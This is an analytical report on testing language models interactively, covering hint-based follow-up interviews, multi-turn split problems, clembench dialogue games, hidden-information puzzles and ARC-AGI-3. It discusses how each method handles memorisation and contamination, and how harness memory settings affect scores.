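One task is to write a program that classifies tweets as positive or negative. It has to load a dataset, clean the text, turn the words into numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. The last three steps depend on the cleaning, so a program that skips only the cleaning scores 1/5. The interviewer has a reference solution and might hint that the program should remove punctuation and common words. If the model then fixes that step, its score rises to 5/5.

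With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, hints raised the average score of o4-mini from 50.6% to 58.9% and that of GPT-4o-mini from 46.8% to 54.0%. They made almost no difference to o3-mini. They lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score from 55.0% to 45.6% and GPT-3.5's from 35.5% to 6.6%. Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's drop to its difficulty in keeping track of earlier corrections and writing out the whole program again. The other changes are less certain, because scores vary so much between tasks that even the larger changes are only about twice their standard error, if the runs with and without hints are treated as independent.

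These results show how well models use feedback, but they can't show whether a model has memorised a solution. A model that has memorised the solution may not need hints, and one that hasn't may get it from the interviewer. In one published hint, the interviewer told o3-mini exactly which function, dataset and configuration to use, "as shown in the reference solution". The models gained most on requirements that involved datasets and the software environment, where hints can supply details that are hard to work out. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that overly specific hints can leak the solution during the test. Experts rated 100 of the hints for relevance and usefulness, giving them an average of 4.32 out of 5, but a hint that gives away the answer can be both relevant and useful.

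### Problems split across several messages

Revealing a familiar problem in pieces might also make it harder for a model to recall the answer. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split up problems from public benchmarks in this way, including HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one problem, the user first asks how much profit a man made from buying, repairing and selling a house, then gives the purchase price, the cost of the repairs and the rise in value in later messages.

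A simulated user reveals at most one piece of the problem per turn, choosing the piece that best fits the conversation. The model can attempt an answer at any point and is scored on its best attempt. Laban and colleagues compared these conversations with two single-message versions of each problem, one in the original wording and one that listed all the pieces as bullet points. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each version of each problem ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

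With the bullet points, the models kept an average of 95.1% of their performance on the original wording. When the pieces came one at a time in conversation, performance fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 91.7 on the original mathematics problems, 89.7 on the bullet points and 70.7 in conversation.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each problem, Laban and colleagues defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% in conversation, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models often answered too early, guessed the missing details and then relied on their wrong guesses.

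Newer models have the same weakness, but estimates of its size vary widely. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team reran the test, the drop was 33%, though only 10 to 20% for some models on Python tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the six tasks with the pieces in a more logical order. GPT-5.2's average fell from about 91 to 48.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 94.7 to 60.8.

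Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, mostly found smaller losses. In their simplest version, the user adds missing details in two further messages. In the hardest, the user also changes some details and switches to a different task, twice each, before arriving at the original problem. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy in per cent:

| Benchmark | Whole problem at once | Details added later | Details added, details changed and tasks switched |
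|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 99.0 | 96.0 | 80.5 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 80.0 | 76.0 | 71.0 |
| BrowseComp+ (search) | 65.0 | 46.0 | 57.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 86.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The test's set-up seems to affect the drop in scores at least as much as the model does. On mathematics problems from GSM8K, GPT-5.1 lost only 1 point when Tack and colleagues added the details later, while the newer GPT-5.2 lost about 25 points in Liu and colleagues' test. Tack and colleagues use a simulated user that mostly follows a fixed script, and their software marks only the final answer. Liu and colleagues split the problems into more pieces and use a simulated user that responds to the model.

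Limits on tool use can also lower scores sharply. In the hardest version, GPT-5.1's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 72% to 0%. The model kept reaching its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, and it spent most of those calls looking through the code.

### Why the drop doesn't measure contamination

Most of the drop must come from receiving the information over several turns, because the bullet-point version also changes the form of the problems and lowers the models' scores only slightly. The drop is therefore not a good measure of how much of a benchmark score came from memorisation, even though HumanEval and GSM8K are old and public.

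A leak can even make the drop smaller, because a model that recognises the house problem from the first message can give the memorised profit straight away and get full marks. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring would reward this.

The formula for an inflated score, p + c·r·(1 − p), shows how large this effect could be. Say a clean model solves 90% of the problems when it gets them whole and 60% when it gets them in pieces, a relative drop of 33%. If half of the problems leak (c = 0.5) and the model always recalls the answers (r = 1), its scores rise to 95% and 80%, and the drop shrinks to 16%. If it recalls the answers only when it sees the whole problem, its scores are 95% and 60%, a drop of 37%. The same leak can therefore halve the drop or slightly increase it, depending on whether the model also recalls the answers when it gets the problems in pieces.

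The results on SWE-bench Verified are also evidence against contamination as the cause of the drop. OpenAI found that several leading models could reproduce material from this benchmark, so if contamination were the cause, its scores should have been among those that fell most. But in Tack and colleagues' hardest version, it had the smallest relative drop of the four benchmarks for both GPT-5.5 (7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2%). This evidence is only suggestive, because Tack and colleagues used just 50 of the benchmark's tasks and OpenAI tested earlier models.

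Researchers can also recover much of the lost performance without changing the problems. Liu and colleagues had another model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5 to 72.6. They argue that ambiguity in what users say causes the drop, and that better training alone can't fix it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) is evidence against the claim about training, because its training method recovered 75 to 100% of the gap between the bullet-point and split versions. The drop would then be largely a conversational weakness that developers can fix through training, even if the benchmark has leaked.

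A tester could check split problems for a leak in the same way as rewritten scenarios, by taking models trained before and after the old problems appeared and comparing how they do on those problems and on equally difficult new ones. Giving each model both sets of problems, whole and in pieces, would also show how much a leak helps in conversation.

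## How do dialogue games and hidden-information puzzles test a model?

A follow-up interview needs one language model to write the questions and often another to judge the replies. A game can work without either, because an ordinary program can apply the rules for legal moves and winning. In *clembench*, Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) turned five simple games into such tests, and their group at the University of Potsdam has since added more.

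### One episode of Taboo

In Taboo, one player describes a word without using it or any of several related words, and the other player tries to guess it. In clembench, the same language model usually plays both parts, in two separate conversations. A program called the game master prompts each player, checks each message and passes it to the other player.

Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, print part of an episode in which Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, played both sides. The word was "ugly":

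1. The game master gave the describer the word, three forbidden words (displeasing, despicable and unattractive) and the required format, a brief message starting with "CLUE:".
2. The describer offered "something that is not pleasing to the eye, often making a bad impression".
3. The game master checked the format and looked for forbidden words. The clue passed, although "pleasing" is very close to "displeasing".
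4. The game master sent the guesser the clue with a separate set of instructions, which explained the game from the other side and asked for a single word after "GUESS:". The guesser did not see the target or the forbidden words.
5. The guesser answered "eyesore". The game master passed this on to the describer and asked for another clue.

The guesser has three attempts. A correct guess on attempt n scores 100/n, and a failure scores 0. If the second clue had produced "ugly", the episode would have scored 50. Taboo meets the stricter definition of an interactive test because the describer's next clue has to steer the guesser away from "eyesore", a word that nobody could have predicted when writing the test.

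If a player keeps sending messages in the wrong form, the game master aborts the episode. For each model, clembench therefore reports the percentage of episodes played to the end and the average quality score on those episodes. The overall "clemscore" is the product of the two on a scale of 0 to 100, so a model that finishes 90% of its episodes with an average quality of 80 gets 72. A low clemscore can come from bad play or bad formatting, and readers can use the separate figures to tell which. Open models improved a lot on clembench between June 2023 and May 2024, partly because they got better at following the format.

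An episode's score measures the two players' joint performance, so a failed game of Taboo doesn't show whether the clues were poor or the guesser missed good ones.

### New words without new answer keys

clembench separates a game from its instances. The game consists of the rules, the prompt templates and the program that enforces them, while an instance supplies the details for one episode, such as the word "ugly" and its three forbidden words. Nobody has to write down a correct clue. Any legal clue will do if it leads the guesser to the word, so a designer can make a new instance without a reference answer.

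The work needed to create new instances depends on the game. For Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word from feedback on each letter, software can draw new words from a list. Software can also generate new pictures for a game where one player instructs the other to reproduce a grid of characters. For Taboo, once the existing list runs out, someone has to choose sensible forbidden words by hand.

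The same separation makes it easier to test models in other languages. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) converted 14 games into 30 languages by translating the prompts, feedback messages, parsing rules and word lists, without changing the program that runs each game.

In *clembench2024*, Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024) replaced the instances in every game to test whether new ones change the results. They compared the new ranking of 19 models with the old one using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.71, so about 85% of pairs kept their order. Beyer and colleagues take this as a sign that clembench measures skill at the games rather than familiarity with particular instances.

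That conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. The researchers had also corrected some parsing and scoring rules, so new instances weren't the only change. Also, a leak that helps every model about equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Running both sets of instances under the same rules and comparing each model's two scores would be a better test.

### What clembench scores can support

Version 2.0 of the benchmark has 14 text games with 817 instances in total. A model with 70 billion weights takes about six hours to complete them all on two large graphics processors.

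Beyer and colleagues provided a human comparison by playing 10 to 15 episodes of each of four games themselves. Their quality scores were 72 on Wordle, 80.5 on Taboo, 95.2 on the drawing game and 100 on a game about identifying pictures, an average of 86.93. Schlangen and colleagues later compared this average with 82.23 for o3-mini, the best model on version 2.0 at the time. The human players had worked on the benchmark and knew the games well, so their average is closer to expert than to ordinary performance. They also played so few episodes that the 4.7-point gap could easily be chance.

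In any case, models have improved since then. Hakimov and colleagues published these clemscores in August 2026, from a single run of 400 episodes per language for each model:

| Model | English | Irish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 76.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 30.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 32.4 |
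| Mistral-Large-3 | 54.6 | 19.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.6 | 16.9 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 6.9 |

A clemscore can't be higher than the quality score it includes, so GPT-5.4's average quality in English was at least 91.8. That is above the human average, although the model played 14 games and people played a different set of four. The English games may soon stop separating the best models, but they still separate the others, and the gaps are even wider in Irish. No native speaker checked the Irish translation, but GPT-5.4's score shows that a model can play well with it.

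Beyer and colleagues also compared clembench's ranking with those of Chatbot Arena and HELM. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who chat with two of them and choose the better reply. HELM is a collection of benchmarks with reference answers. Clembench agreed with Chatbot Arena on about 82% of pairs among 30 shared models (Kendall's tau of 0.65), and with HELM on about 70% of pairs among 18 shared models (tau of 0.39). Beyer and colleagues conclude that clembench is closer to tests based on real interaction, even though it needs no human participants.

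The correlations are good evidence that clembench measures something related to what Chatbot Arena's users prefer, but much weaker evidence that it is closer to Chatbot Arena than to HELM. The two comparisons use different sets of models, and by a rough calculation the difference between the correlations is only slightly larger than its standard error. The models also ranged from very weak to the best of 2024, so most reasonable tests would rank many pairs of them in the same order. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that clembench can rank two leading models correctly.

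### How much can one question reveal?

Some clembench games depend on asking good questions. In GuessWhat, one player must identify an object by asking the other yes/no questions. Several newer benchmarks consist entirely of such tasks, where the tester hides information and the model has to ask for what it needs.

Suppose one of the hire shop's 16 bicycles has a slow puncture, and each bicycle is equally likely to have it. If the model asks whether the punctured bicycle's number is 8 or lower, either answer leaves eight candidates. Three more questions that halve the candidates leave four, then two, then one, so four yes/no questions are enough. Three can't guarantee finding the bicycle, because three answers have only eight possible combinations.

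An answer that halves the possibilities carries one bit of information. For a yes/no question where the chance of a "yes" is p, the average is:

information = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A yes/no question gives an average of 1 bit of information when p, the probability of a "yes", is 1/2. When the model asks "Is it bicycle 7?", p is 1/16 and the average is only 0.34 bits, because the answer is usually "no", which rules out only one bicycle. The model needs 4 bits (log₂ 16) to identify the right bicycle, so guessing one at a time is slow.

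This gives a tester a simple check for leakage. After one perfect question, a model has a one-in-eight chance of guessing the right bicycle. One correct guess could be luck, but a model that only guessed would get five or more of ten such puzzles right about 0.4% of the time. A model that does so was probably trained on the puzzles, unless the answers weren't equally likely. For example, if the puncture is always in the oldest bicycle, a sensible model would try that one first.

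### Puzzles with a judge and a limit on questions

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models use a limited number of questions. One test uses 46 situation puzzles, short stories that seem to make no sense until the solver works out a hidden explanation. A judge model has the explanation. The tested model gets 20 rounds, and in each it can either ask a yes/no question or propose a solution.

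The judge answers a question with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". "Both" means the question mixes true and false parts or is too vague, and "irrelevant" means the answer does not affect the explanation. When the model proposes a solution, the judge says only whether it is correct. A wrong solution uses up a round, but the model can continue.

Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 of the 46 puzzles (30.4%). GPT-5 mini was second with eight, and Qwen3-max came last of the six models with two. When Yue and colleagues allowed Gemini 3 Flash only five rounds, it solved eight. The benchmark is too small for a precise ranking, since the six-puzzle gap between first and second place could be chance.

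Yue and colleagues also asked the models to explain each story without asking any questions, and no model solved a single puzzle. This is a useful check for memorisation because the researchers had chosen stories that don't contain enough information for a solution, so a model would have needed no questions only if it had memorised the explanation. Like other recall tests, it can miss a partial memory that only helps a model ask about the right things, but it is easy to repeat on later models.

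The mathematics test by Yue and colleagues uses 52 difficult problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark. The model can ask a judge, which has a reference solution, whether an intermediate step is right. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 76.9% of the problems this way and Kimi K2 solved 34.6%. Repeated independent attempts using about the same number of tokens scored roughly 20 to 50% lower. The researchers interpret this as a sign that ordinary testing underestimates what models can do.

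That comparison favours the interactive version. When the token counts were matched, Grok got only one independent attempt, while the interactive version gave it up to 20 rounds of feedback from a judge that had the solution. Some of the gain must come from what the judge reveals. The result shows that models can use such help, but not that they could have solved the problems without it.

In a third test, the model rebuilds a web page from an incomplete description and can ask one yes/no question about the original per round. Every model scored higher with twenty rounds than with one, but by no more than four points. Changing the models that describe and judge the pages had a much larger effect. One such change lowered Grok's score from 57.2 to 31.3, while all six models in the main experiment scored between 49 and 58. The models' ranking stayed much the same, so the scores are more useful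 for comparing models under one judge than as absolute measurements.

Yue and colleagues' two game tests have no judge. In the first, six models played 5,000 hands of poker at ten separate tables. Gemini 3 Flash won an average of 31.8 chips per hand, Grok 27.9 and GPT-5 mini 22.2. The order of these three is uncertain because results varied widely between tables, with standard errors of about 13, 17 and 23 chips.

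The second is a repeated game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if neither does, while a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 3 and the partner loses 1. Qwen3-max, the worst at situation puzzles, did best here, averaging 1.87 points per round. Only Qwen3-max and GPT-5 mini beat both of the simple strategies that Yue and colleagues included for comparison. One of them, tit-for-tat, copies the opponent's previous move.

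### Specialist concepts and generated games

Situation puzzles mostly test reasoning about everyday events. *Query Your Way Out* (Cheng, Yang and Xu, 2026) also tests specialist knowledge. The model has 15 rounds to identify each of 960 obscure concepts from English Wikipedia, such as the rare disease reticular dysgenesis. The concepts cover eight fields, with 120 from each.

In each round, the model writes a multiple-choice question and its answer options. If one of the options is the hidden concept, the model wins. Otherwise, a second model checks the options against the Wikipedia article and reports which are right.

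The limit is tight but not impossible to meet. If each question has four equally likely options and exactly one is right, each answer provides 2 bits of information, so 12 such questions could identify any of the 6.4 million titles that Cheng and colleagues started with. Real questions rarely divide the possibilities so evenly. GPT-5 had the highest success rate, 33.4%, and took an average of 9.2 rounds when it succeeded. Claude Opus 4 reached 27.6% and DeepSeek R1 only 7.2%. The paper dates from October 2026, but these models are from 2025, so the results provide little evidence about current systems.

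Models often guessed too early. DeepSeek R1 named a wrong concept as its answer in an average of 5.1 rounds per puzzle, compared with 0.3 for GPT-5. Each wrong guess ruled out only one candidate. Cheng and colleagues examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and two other open models and found that the models often settled on a few candidates at the start, then asked questions to confirm them.

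This benchmark assumes that the model was trained on Wikipedia, and it tests whether the model can identify a concept it has probably seen there. Only the list of targets must be absent from the training data. A model trained on that list could recognise a target from a few clues, because it would have 960 candidates to consider instead of millions.

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 474 small games that require no specialist knowledge. The model gets the rules and must discover a hidden set, sequence, tree or network by asking questions in a fixed format. A program answers the questions and checks the final answer, so the test needs no judge model. Each game has five levels of difficulty, which makes 2,370 instances.

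Fan and colleagues had language models propose more than 2,000 games and write the code for the selected ones within a common template. The researchers then ran GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 on the games and removed those that were too easy (over 90% success) or too hard (under 10%). About 550 games remained, and the researchers rejected about 70 of these after automatic checks and a manual review.

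Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.2% of the instances, Claude 4.5 solved 73.6%, and GPT-5.4 solved 49.2%. Although the two leading models had almost the same success rate, Claude needed an average of 12.9 turns for the instances it solved, while Gemini needed only 6.8. Claude 4.5 had helped to select the games, which may have affected its score.

Some failures were caused by formatting errors rather than poor reasoning. Fan and colleagues count 316 episodes in which Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the required format. If that count covers the 2,370 instances of the main test, formatting errors account for about half of Gemini's failures.

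Fan and colleagues also tested how models handle a correction. The program answered the model's second question wrongly and corrected the answer one turn later. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 74.2% to 57.6%, and GPT-5.4's from 49.2% to 36.7%. A static benchmark could include a correction in its prompt, but it couldn't test whether a model abandons a line of questioning it has already started.

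In another variation, the researchers gave the abstract games a realistic setting without changing the solution. For example, they turned the nodes of a network into patients who had been in contact. Claude 4.5 lost 1 to 4 points, depending on the difficulty, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3 to 7.

### What can a model still memorise?

Fan and colleagues argue that their games resist contamination because the hidden answer varies and the evidence depends on the model's questions. However, a model could still have memorised a strategy that works for every answer. In their smallest example, the hidden number is between 1 and 4, and a model can always find it by asking whether the number is odd and then whether it is greater than 2. If a model has trained on the game, changing the hidden number doesn't make the task new to it.

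clembench is more exposed, because its games, its instances and more than three gigabytes of transcripts are public. A model trained on the transcripts could remember a clue that leads to "ugly". Since the same model plays both sides, it could use that clue as the describer and recognise it as the guesser. The episode would score 100, like one in which the model had thought of an excellent clue.

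*Playpen* (2025) turns 15 clembench games into a training environment. This is a legitimate use, but it makes clembench scores harder to interpret for models trained there. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) describes a competition for such models, the LM Playschool Challenge, which addresses the problem with three final test sets: 502 public episodes, 1,272 secret episodes of the known kinds, and 360 secret episodes from families of games that are new to the entrants. A model that does well only on the public set has probably memorised instances. If it also does well on the second set but not the third, it has learned the games without becoming much better at unfamiliar ones.

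Comparing results on public and private games is also useful when nobody has deliberately trained on them. In *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 text games whose rules the player must discover, Gemini won about as often on the 21 public games as on the 49 private ones. This is some evidence against a leak into its training data, but Gemini won only 18 games in all, too few to rule out a small one.

Skill at one game may not carry over to another. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of a language model on public clembench transcripts of successful games. Each copy learned one of 15 tasks, with describing and guessing in Taboo counted as two. Training on games about space and pictures sometimes helped with word games such as Taboo. But in a text adventure, where the player explores rooms and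 moves objects, only the copy trained on that game beat the original model, and the other 14 did worse. The researchers set aside only 20 transcripts per task for testing, so small differences may be due to chance.

How well these skills carry over to ordinary conversation is even less certain. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) found that games separate models more clearly than large sets of questions do, but acknowledges that it is hard to say which abilities a game score reflects. Correlation with Chatbot Arena is only indirect evidence about conversation, and the games leave out much of what makes conversation difficult. In the bicycle-hire scenario, the model has to notice that an important fact is missing and ask about it without being told there is a puzzle. The customer may also answer vaguely or lose patience after a few questions.

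## What did ARC-AGI-3 show about unseen interactive environments?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules by playing. It is the best documented test of models in unseen interactive scenarios, but the games contain no words, and nobody talks to the model. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules, but not that it can handle a conversation.

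When the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Eight months later, another model scored 100%.

### Games without instructions

On each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell, and then sees the result. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reproduces the full prompt, which tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, and explains how to reply. The model must work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

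The designers wanted players to need only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, shapes can enclose other shapes, and some things pursue goals. They left out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games therefore have the highest of the three degrees of novelty, like the bicycle shop that takes stamps instead of money.

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the models' providers. It uses the last 55, which are fully private, for a competition. The designers made the private games to share few mechanics with the public ones.

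They also had a practical test of novelty. If one program could solve two games and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, if the separate solutions had 300 and 200 lines, a joint program of 250 lines or fewer would be a sign of overlap.

That test is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves the harder one, so if the shortest possible solution to the harder game is 300 lines, no joint program can be 250 lines. If every program were as short as possible, the test would catch only pairs of games that share a single solution. Real programs are usually longer than necessary, so the test can catch more pairs in practice, but two games could still have a lot in common and pass.

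About ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The figures for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

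### How the score works

Models lose points for using more actions than people do. For each level a model completes, the score is:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the human baseline, the median number among people who completed that level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. With 100 actions it scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error scores close to zero. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition used more informed searches. One trained a network to predict which actions would change the grid, and the other mapped the states it had already seen. Both still tried as many actions as they could and relied on chance to find a winning combination.

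The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the maximum level score as 115%, but its formula caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of 1.32. ARC Prize's current scoring rules also set the limit at 1.15, so the cap must apply after squaring. A model that takes 8 actions against a baseline of 10 therefore scores 1.15, not 1.32. Until April 14, 2026, the limit was 1.0 and the baseline was the second-best human, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The changes raised scores by only about half a point.

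Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. In this invented game with five levels, the model completes the first four:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

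The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 4.75/15, or 31.7%. If it had matched the human baseline on all four levels, it would have scored 10/15, or 66.7%. Playing faster than the baseline wouldn't have raised the score further, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average over all games.

A model can complete some levels and still get a low score. The public games have six to ten levels, and in a game with six, the first level carries only 1/21 of the weight. A model that completed only the first level of every six-level game, as efficiently as people, would score 4.8% on those games.

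The score also depends only on actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. The best run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### Why hidden tasks were not enough in ARC-AGI-1 and 2

The games' unfamiliar mechanics are a response to what happened to two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025). Both are static. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks all differ, and official scores come from tasks that developers can't see.

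A developer can still prepare a model for them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple way to do it:

1. A model writes new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. Software checks the solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and the cycle starts again.

After a model has practised on millions of such tasks, any hidden task is likely to resemble one of them. The practice raises p, the success rate on tasks of this kind, but the model may be no better at anything else. No test item has leaked, so c in the formula for an inflated score is still zero.

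The foundation believes this happened to both benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Its published evidence is a passage of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or explaining that the numbers stood for colours. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's colour code.

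This is strong evidence that Gemini had seen much ARC-AGI material. It is weaker evidence that Gemini was trained on look-alike tasks, since it could have learned the same code from the public tasks and years of discussion about them. It also doesn't show how much Gemini's score rose as a result. Some competitors openly train on look-alikes. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with a small model trained on synthetic tasks, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

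When ARC Prize announced a prize for ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that "these games can't be memorized" because of the hidden set. That should hold for the individual games while they stay secret, but developers could still train a model on similar games without seeing the hidden ones.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The foundation distinguishes two ways to get a misleadingly high score on ARC-AGI-3. Task-specific overfitting means giving a system knowledge of particular games and then testing it on those games. To show how easy this is, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human players' moves. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training it on many imitations of them or by building strategies for them into the harness. In the refund example, task-specific overfitting would be memorising the bicycle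 shop's policy, and domain-specific overfitting would be practising on thousands of invented shops.

An experiment with harnesses illustrates the second problem. The foundation asked researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, including games the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

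The TR87 result shows that the model could read the grids and enter moves correctly, so something else caused its failure without the harness. But the foundation also concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games, and these two results only partly support that. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with, so the harness did carry over to TR87. BP35 also seems to be the harder game, since half of the human players finished TR87 and only one in seven finished BP35.

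### From 0.5% to 100%

The scores below are for the semi-private games. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every model and lets models keep only the notes they choose to write. In September, ARC Prize reported results for GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter, which also uses memory features built by the model's provider.

| Released or tested | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
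|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the Astra scores for September, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the later scores under the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but this is presumably an adapter score because the model got 81.2% under the standard one. ARC Prize runs each model only once on the 55 games. A score near 70% could have a standard error of up to 6 points as an estimate of how a model would do on other games of this kind, so the order of the leading models isn't certain.

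Not every model improved this much. The same list includes several smaller models that do very well on ARC-AGI-1 and almost nothing here:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

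Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the two static benchmarks but are 70 points apart on the interactive one. A model's high score on unseen static puzzles is therefore a poor guide to its performance in an unseen game. Heavy training on ARC-style grids could explain the difference, since it would raise scores on the static benchmarks but not the interactive one. Another possible explanation is that a game requires a model to keep track of many moves, which a single puzzle doesn't. Some of the gap could also come from the harness, if ARC Prize tested only Sonnet with the adapter.

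### How much was memory?

The most widely shared comparison in September was GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores came from different harnesses and that TNW's own launch coverage had omitted this. Under the standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Giving Astra the adapter raised it another 37 points, to 99.9%.

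OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. In July, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 40 turns.

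OpenAI changed two settings, one to retain the model's reasoning and the other, called compaction, to summarise old material instead of dropping it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an equally clear effect in its own tests of Astra. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% under the standard harness.

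ARC Prize examined the early failures in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, using 160 recordings of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint or dipped the container in it, but it never combined these observations into a plan. In another, it completed the first level with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, and kept that idea in the second level, where it no longer worked. ARC Prize interpreted such cases as failures to build a model of the game. Given the results above, some of them may instead have happened because the harness kept deleting the model's reasoning.

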